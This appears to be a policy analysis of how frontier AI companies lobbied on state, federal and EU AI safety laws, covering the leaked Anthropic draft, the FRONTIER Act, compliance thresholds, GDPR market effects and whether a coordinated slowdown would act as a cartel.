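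In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. It complained of 781 AI-related state bills. In return for relief from them, companies would work with the federal government voluntarily. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to choose a voluntary scheme, because the rivals could stay out.

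The same submission called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and proposed that countries wanting the freest access to American chips should keep out Chinese equipment and Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. OpenAI then said that it didn't want to stop people using models like DeepSeek and was only proposing conditions on exports. Chinese developers would still have lost customers abroad under those conditions. This proposal supports Sacks's accusation better than any of OpenAI's other public requests.

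### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the largest models for failing to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should set the rules. Google and Meta objected too. Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked the bill's author to drop a proposed new regulator and to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of telling them how to prevent hypothetical ones. This dismayed some safety advocates, because a penalty imposed after a disaster comes too late for the people it killed. The author accepted many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

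Anthropic weakened a bill and then gave it lukewarm support. Critics of weak rules can fairly count this against the company, but it doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors, because the parts it removed would have applied to all of them.

The following spring Anthropic took a bigger risk. Congress was considering a ban on state regulation of AI, which would have spared Anthropic as well as other AI companies. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying members to vote against the ban, which annoyed the White House. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

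SB 53, California's second attempt, mostly required companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, writing that it preferred federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Amodei said a year later that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that California treat a company as complying if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with the federal government.

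Clark worried that the first version of the RAISE Act, a similar bill in New York, could bring multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations and hurt smaller companies. That version, however, covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version with lower fines in December 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

This is the usual pattern in the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest failed while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. That helps explain why both companies could support the laws that passed. Readers can therefore learn little about a company from its endorsement of one of these laws, and more from the fights over bills that would have changed what companies do.

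### Illinois and Massachusetts

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would shield developers of frontier models from liability if their AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if AI helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

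A shield like this would protect every company that builds frontier models, so it would not hold back a competitor that also builds them. It would remove one of the main reasons to be careful. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that such catastrophes are a serious possibility, unless the company wanted to avoid paying for one.

Anthropic would also have benefited from the shield, so its opposition counts in its favour. Karpf complained that Anthropic only supports regulation it has already prepared for, but a company can't prepare for a lawsuit over a hundred deaths the way it can prepare to publish a safety plan. Opposing a new exemption is easier than asking for stricter liability, but it is a step in the direction Karpf wanted.

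The clearest comparison is in Massachusetts, where Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of the same bill. That summer Anthropic endorsed the stronger version, which included regular outside testing and public findings. Axios reported a six-month interval between tests, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported four months. Weeks later, in July, OpenAI endorsed a version that left out both the testing and the state attorney general's power to sue. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the country needed "a coherent national framework" to evaluate new models quickly.

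Anthropic already worked with outside testers, so the stronger bill might have been easier for it to comply with than for its rivals. But the bill would also have exposed Anthropic to public reports it didn't write and to lawsuits by a state official, and a company looking only for an advantage over OpenAI had safer ways to get one.

### Rival campaign funds

Election spending is divided in much the same way. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour a single, light set of national rules and opposes those who want strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

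Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own money, so the donation wasn't formally OpenAI's. But OpenAI publicly welcomed the RAISE Act within weeks of when a fund backed by Brockman, its president, targeted one of the people who wrote the act. The donation is probably better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders think of state regulation than the company's public welcome.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want safeguards on AI. Meta set up its own funds with tens of millions of dollars to back state candidates friendly to the industry.

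Campaign spending is a decent guide to how strict a company wants the rules to be, because a company is unlikely to spend $20 million on a position it doesn't care about. But it is a poor guide to the details of those rules, because a candidate who promises "AI safety" might later vote for a testing law that entrenches Anthropic or for one whose tests would have detected a dangerous Claude model.

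### Anthropic's plan for Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal law alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would let governments block dangerous AI deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares, according to the article, while Congress discussed trading preemption of state AI laws for online safety legislation.

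A month later, Anthropic was resisting one way of writing that power into law. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bipartisan Senate bill on advanced AI when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the law to make companies disclose their systems' risks to the public, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions.

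Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the June framework, but its proposals for evaluators inside the companies and coordination with China were not yet in a form Congress could vote on. On October 16, Politico published the text Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill, which dealt with the older proposals.

### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other representatives on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. Both texts require outside evaluators and define catastrophe in nearly the same way, with thresholds of 50 deaths or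 serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They differ in how much authority they give the government.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them and can revoke a licence | They register with the department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The department has to persuade a federal court |
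| Rulemaking | The department sets minimum standards for safety plans and evaluators, and updates them | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides much the same rules, and stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

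The evaluators may matter most, since they would supply much of what the government knows about a model. Anthropic's draft let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A developer could replace an evaluator that was too strict, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

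Developers would hire their evaluators under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) too, but an evaluator would first have to prove its independence from the AI industry and get the department to approve its methods. The department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. An evaluator that was too lenient with a customer would therefore risk losing the licence its whole business depends on.

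Blocking a model was the most disputed part. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the steps:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
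- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
- Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones are crimes.

Anthropic's draft reversed the order, requiring the department to win in court before it could stop anything. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it didn't require the judge to consider the harm of taking no action against the model.

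Neither procedure would work well on an open-weight model after release, because no order could recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this without forbidding release. It counts releasing the weights as a possible "substantial modification", so the developer might have to publish a new risk assessment first.

Hashim also objects that Anthropic's draft combines preemption with rigid rules. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, not the states or the department, and Congress had taken years to get this far. He finds this indefensible from a company whose co-founder had recently said AI might fully automate its own improvement within a year. And he argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

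### A less hostile reading

The FRONTIER Act also contained much of this preemption. Three months before the leak, Bullock (2026) reviewed the proposal that the Act grew out of in *Congress Should Do Something*. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would preempt so many state laws. By that standard, the preemption in Anthropic's draft was somewhat worse than the already bad preemption in the leading bill.

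Hashim credits it with good rules on company security, and with provisions for models that escape containment and for the risks of automated AI research. Mowshowitz called it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted it was better than passing nothing.

A developer could reasonably want a judge involved. Anthropic had learned from the Pentagon's blacklisting and June's export controls how badly a dispute with the administration could hurt it. A Secretary of Commerce who could halt a model on a preliminary finding could also threaten to do so over something unrelated to safety, and could do this to any developer, including one that publishes its weights.

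Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power but thinks Anthropic got the balance wrong. He says the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

### How Anthropic answered

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied over the weekend after the leak, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. He agreed that the preemption language needed work, and wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. But he said some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law unless it limited state or federal regulation.

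Cimino mostly defended the court procedure, comparing it to the way the government deals with urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model should be "guarded against abuse", but shouldn't be so hard to invoke that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. A court procedure that fast would address much of the objection.

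Amodei at first said only that the company could have handled the matter better. He gave a fuller account in December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that he had not read the document, that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning concepts into a complete text, and that the preemption language was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would join the lobbying himself in the coming months.

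This explanation is believable for preemption, since Anthropic had used political capital to fight it in 2025, but weaker for the limits on blocking a model. Punchbowl reported that the company had objected in July to giving the Commerce Department a standing injunction power, so its lobbyists had tried to keep that power narrow before the October draft. If Amodei didn't read the text, it is weak evidence of his own beliefs, but it is still what his company was asking Congress to pass.

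In November, after the leak, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

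The wait would be an odd barrier to propose against competitors, because it would bind the leader first. Two or three months is a large part of the leader's advantage over open-weight models, which has lately been four to seven months, at least in hacking. The testing and the evaluators fit Sacks's view better, because challengers near the frontier would have to accept them too. The plan would also remove much of the freedom that the October draft protected for Anthropic, though how much depends on whether the government would have to ask a judge first.

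### What companies put in public comments

Companies also try to influence federal agencies, which usually ask for written comments before they make a rule. Critics worry that industry could capture this process by overwhelming officials with technical material that other groups can't match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and very short submissions. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, then compared businesses with other groups at equal comment length.

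Universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, which suggests that firms may leave the formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

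About half of businesses' comments cited their own research, a rate that didn't differ reliably from other groups'. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. Preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through the information they provide. They think companies have far bigger advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They also say the small number of citations is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

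The study doesn't show what anyone asked for or whether a rule changed as a result. It also groups AI developers with every other kind of business that commented, so an OpenAI letter requesting preemption is in the same category as a hospital chain's request for clearer definitions. The study is mainly useful here for narrowing down where to look for capture. If companies are capturing AI policy, they are probably doing it in places like the offices where Anthropic's draft was circulating, rather than by outdoing university professors on citations.

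### Which view fits which company

OpenAI's record fits the view that the companies want weak rules. It asked for lighter treatment in Europe, opposed SB 1047, sought to replace state laws with voluntary cooperation, and backed both the liability shield in Illinois and the milder bill in Massachusetts. The 2023 licensing proposal is an exception, but Altman abandoned it within two years. OpenAI has also sought to burden particular rivals, mainly Chinese ones in 2025, and Palazzolo and Efrati reported that it lobbied with Anthropic to bring lagging American competitors under government review. Those requests are too narrow to support Sacks's theory, and most of what OpenAI wanted would have helped its competitors as well.

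Meta fits the same view more simply. It opposed SB 1047, refused in July 2025 to sign the EU code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and paid for its own campaign funds. Meta gave away its best models for part of that time, so it may have been defending open weights, but it has kept lobbying for light rules while selling closed models. There is less evidence about Google. Its opposition to SB 1047 and Hassabis's preference for starting with voluntary checks both suggest that it favors mild rules, although Hassabis wants the checks to become mandatory if the tests prove reliable.

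Anthropic is harder to classify. Since 2025 it has mostly acted in the states as the first camp would want, supporting rules that would bind it and opposing an exemption that would have protected it. Its requests on chips, distillation and the review of lagging competitors would help its business, which partly supports Sacks's case. But the leaked draft doesn't fit his theory, because a rule that the government can barely enforce doesn't hold back any company's rivals. It doesn't fit Anthropic's reputation either, because on the power to stop a model, Anthropic asked for much the same thing as a company that wanted to be left alone.

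## Who bears the cost of frontier rules, and whether rivals have been held back

The laws specify who has to comply and with what. The laws' effect on competition is harder to judge, because the first American state law on frontier models took effect only in January 2026.

### Who has to comply

All of these laws have a coverage threshold, a level of computing, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. They measure computing by the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens it trains on, then by six.

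| Law | Status | Models covered | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Anyone who trains such a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue, light ones below |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Amended before it took effect | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model | Those that spent over $5 million on one model and $100 million in total |
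| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Basic duties from about 10²³ operations, strict ones from 10²⁵ | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | More than 10²⁶ operations | Three tiers, by revenue and AI spending over three years |

SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would have covered a startup that spent its investors' money on one very large training run. It would have covered a company that fine-tuned someone else's model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

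*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires much less of small companies. A developer above a revenue threshold has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model. A developer below the threshold has to publish only a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the model card that most developers already write meets this requirement. Both have to report serious incidents. The revenue of affiliated companies counts toward the threshold, so Google couldn't escape the full duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

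According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, amendments meant to satisfy opponents raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Anyone hoping to burden mid-sized rivals would have wanted the lower threshold.

New York's law moved the same way. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the provisions that the amendments removed, including a yearly outside audit, a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk, and a clause on distilled models. That clause could have covered cheap models trained on a stronger model's outputs, which is how many open models are made. Large developers will have to register and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. Universities doing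 research are exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host or build on other developers' models are also exempt.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by both revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Everyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it and disclose incidents. Large developers must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit, and only very large ones need a licensed evaluator. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies", according to the Office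 of Rep. Obernolte.

A revenue test protects developers who give their models away, because they tend to earn little from them. It also protects rich laboratories that have nothing to sell. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, for example, could spend billions on training and still avoid California's full duties if it had no product. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft from June 2026 that set a revenue threshold even for the lowest tier. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue threshold for that tier, so a nonprofit that trained a big enough model could have to file a report.

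### Where Europe's exemption for open models stops

The EU AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models, which makes it the most likely of these laws to reach a small company. It compensates partly by exempting open models from some duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of an open model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The developer must still follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The summary is probably the least welcome of these five duties, since developers have been sued over what they trained on.

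To qualify for the exemption, the developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence has to let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer can't charge for it. Many well-known open-weight models fail this test. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* gives two examples of terms that lose the exemption: a limit to noncommercial use and a requirement for a separate licence above a certain number of users. Llama 2 had a user limit of this kind, and Muse Spark Open's separate agreement for high-earning companies looks very similar.

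The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

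A business that adapts an open model usually doesn't take on a developer's duties. Those duties apply only if the business uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and then only to its own changes.

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can now examine models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act sets the ceiling at whichever amount is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 percent of it. Fines have to be proportionate, so a small company would probably pay far less, though the ceiling may still worry it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, simplified documentation for small and mid-sized firms.

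### A fixed cost, with and without a threshold

Suppose complying with a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That figure and the revenues in the table are invented for illustration, and only the $500 million threshold is real.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05 percent | 0.05 percent |
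| $600 million | 1.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
| $100 million | 10 percent | Nothing |

Without a threshold, the rule could put the smallest company out of business if its profit margin is below 10 percent or it depends on investors' money. A threshold prevents the largest company from gaining an advantage over the smallest.

The strategy Salop and Scheffman described needs a rule that makes each additional sale more expensive for small competitors, so that they sell less and the price goes up. A flat yearly cost doesn't do that, so a small company that pays the $10 million and survives will charge what it charged before. A fixed cost helps the leader mainly by making small companies close or by discouraging people from starting them, and a threshold prevents most of that.

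The company with $600 million in revenue is worse off than either of the others expected to be, because it has competitors just below the threshold that pay nothing. A company with exactly $500 million in revenue and a 20 percent margin earns $100 million in profit. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs another $50 million in sales to earn the same profit. That could tempt an ordinary business to stay small, but an AI company whose revenue doubles every year would add those sales in less than two months.

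### Duties that an open developer can't carry out

Developers of open models can't monitor, fix or withdraw the copies on other people's computers, however much they spend, and this is a bigger problem for them than money. A closed developer can do all three cheaply with the copies it runs itself. Exempting small companies from the rules doesn't solve the problem, because Meta would have the same difficulty as a startup.

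AI Frontiers makes this argument about licences, export controls and vague liability rules, all of which are easier to obey for a company that still has custody of its model. A law can avoid the problem if its authors think about it, and several did:

- California requires large developers to protect "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act says "nonpublic" ones. Neither asks anyone to guard a file that is already free to download.
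- SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, but in its final form this applied only to copies they controlled.
- The EU's code of practice for AI models asks developers to secure their weights until they publish them.
- In New York, a developer that reports an incident involving a version somebody else modified may explain the limits of what it knows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes this from the governor's approval memo.

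Other duties remain difficult for developers of open models. SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care to keep modified versions of their models from causing a catastrophe, but they can't supervise modifications by strangers. Under the EU's rules, the publisher of a very large open model has to track serious incidents, though it may never hear about most of them. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough that the model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. For an open model, they couldn't rely on classifiers, because any user can run the model without them.

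The tiers also matter here because few companies that publish powerful models have more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Meta and Google do, but a startup like Reflection doesn't. The hardest duty for an open model would therefore fall mostly on companies that can also sell a closed one. They would lose one option for releasing the model, whereas the same duty might put a smaller company out of business.

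According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover a model, its fine-tuned versions, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates, and others who knowingly act together with them. But someone who had downloaded the weights before the order and had no connection to the developer could apparently keep running them.

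Lawmakers can spare open developers impossible duties, but usually only by giving up on controlling the model after release. Howard would consider that sensible. Someone who fears homemade viruses would want the government to do more before release, which brings back the dispute over testing.

### Do the thresholds become a cliff?

AI Frontiers warned in August 2025 that exemptions for cheaper models create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier. As open models improve, they lose the exemption, and their developers suddenly face rules written with closed companies in mind.

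Some models have crossed the EU's threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, nearly four times the limit. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already asked for a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including Bengio supported revising it. Bengio's support suggests that there was a safety case for revision as well as an industry one, since a threshold that catches ordinary models wastes the regulator's time.

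In the United States the drop is much smaller. Training Llama 3.1 took less than half of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's rules begin to apply. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so by the rule of thumb Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3, the model on which it built R1. Later training also counts, and companies rarely say how much of it they do, so Muse Spark Open might be closer to the threshold than this estimate suggests. But California would require only a short report and the disclosure of incidents from a small developer that crossed it. AI Frontiers worried mostly about liability for what other people do with a model, and SB 53, which became law a month later, didn't impose that liability.

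Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. California's Department of Technology has to suggest changes every year, starting by January 2027, and to listen to open-source developers when it does.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and a threshold based on it can catch safe models as well as miss dangerous ones. By the same rule of thumb, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1 needed only a little more, yet it came close to the frontier. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of compute, so an open model could become quite dangerous without reaching either threshold.

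California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law, so small developers can't count on keeping their exemption. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's successors turn out to be below the compute threshold, people who worry about attacks will want a lower threshold or one based on test results. Testing what a model can do would be fairer than counting operations, but it would bring a startup under the rules if its cheap model turned out to be good at hacking.

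### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Economists have a better record to study in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applied to nearly every company that handled Europeans' personal data, with few exceptions for small ones.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than big ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

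Most of the 17 percent effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. It lasted only in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Critics of regulation often cite the 17 percent without mentioning that most of it faded. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) also found a relative gain for Google in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, which tracked about 110,000 websites for 18 months. Google lost some business when websites cut back, but less than its competitors did.

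*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The researchers estimate that the GDPR drove about a third of the available apps out of the store and that half as many new apps arrived. Many of the apps that left had hardly any users. The missing new apps are the greater loss, since nobody can know in advance which app will become popular.

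These studies support the critics on one point, that a safety or privacy rule can help a large company that never asked for it. They apply best to rules without a threshold, such as the EU's basic duties for AI models, and much less to SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, which exempt nearly all small companies. Privacy law also favours firms like Google because a company with its own users can ask them for consent directly, an advantage that has no close equivalent in AI testing.

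Another part of the result might also apply to laws with thresholds. Some small vendors lost business because websites feared being blamed for a vendor's mistakes, regardless of how much the vendor itself spent on compliance. A hospital buying AI models could have the same fear. If the law requires Anthropic to have a safety framework and outside audits, the hospital's lawyers may insist on the same from every vendor, and a legally exempt startup would have to pay for an audit or lose the sale.

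### A slowdown as a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less, usually by charging more or producing less. Each of the leading AI companies spends billions on training partly because the others do. If they agreed to stop training more powerful models for six months, they would all save money. They could keep selling their current models, whose prices would fall more slowly without better ones to replace them. Customers would pay more as a result, even if the companies had agreed for sincere reasons.

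American antitrust law forbids most agreements of this kind, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Such cooperation can also go wrong. In 1969 the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

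AI companies that wanted to agree on a slowdown among themselves would need antitrust relief, meaning a law or official decision that permits the agreement. The Defense Production Act already allows something similar in emergencies. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies if the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the Covid pandemic. An agreement that officials supervise is less likely to turn into price fixing than one that executives make privately.

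The companies wouldn't need an exemption if Congress ordered the slowdown, and they are free to lobby for such an order together. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would work this way. The companies would take a greater legal risk if they adopted common rules on their own, as he had suggested in September.

The usual reply to the cartel charge is that a pause by the leaders lets everyone else catch up. A cartel works only if outsiders can't take its customers. If an open model is six months behind and its developer keeps going, one three-month pause halves the gap and a second closes it, leaving the leaders no advantage to protect. Challengers that rely on distillation would still catch up somewhat, but more slowly, because they would have no new models to copy.

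This reply works only if the outsiders are free to continue. If the same law delayed any model that came near the frontier, or stopped developers from publishing its weights, challengers could catch up with the leaders but never pass them. The leaders would then have something very close to a government-enforced cartel. The details of which models the proposal covers would settle the matter better than anyone's motives. Anthropic has said it would prefer to slow only the best models, but it has also lobbied with OpenAI for reviews of lagging competitors.

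Safety advocates face an awkward trade-off. A pause that exempts challengers is fair to them, but within months they would be building models as dangerous as the ones the leaders had agreed not to build.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The most expensive government action for any AI company in 2026 was probably the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on June 12. It required the company to block every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes the company as saying that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg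 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions on June 30, 18 days later, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

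Anthropic has not said what this cost. By August its revenue was running at about $180 million a day. If the order had interrupted a tenth of that revenue, the company would have lost more than $300 million, or about 30 times the invented yearly cost in the earlier example. The actual loss could be much lower, because many customers pay for a subscription and others could switch to an older Anthropic model.

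The order doesn't fit the claim that Anthropic has captured the government. It doesn't disprove Sacks's charge, though, since a company can ask for rules to hurt its rivals and then suffer from a rule it never wanted. Anthropic could obey within hours because it controlled every copy of its model, and the order shows that such control can hurt a closed developer badly.

The FRONTIER Act might have spared Anthropic some of this. It would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and each order would have to state its basis. Officials who described their concern as espionage or export policy might still avoid those limits. Even so, a leading company could want this part of the law to protect itself from a sudden order, and open developers would get the same protection.

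### Prices, customers and new companies

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) measures what customers pay for AI models, using records from OpenRouter, a service that sells software developers access to hundreds of them. Closed models processed about 80 percent of the text on average, although they cost six times as much as open ones. At that share and price, closed models would have collected about 96 percent of the money. Customers often chose a closed model even when a cheaper open one scored better on benchmarks.

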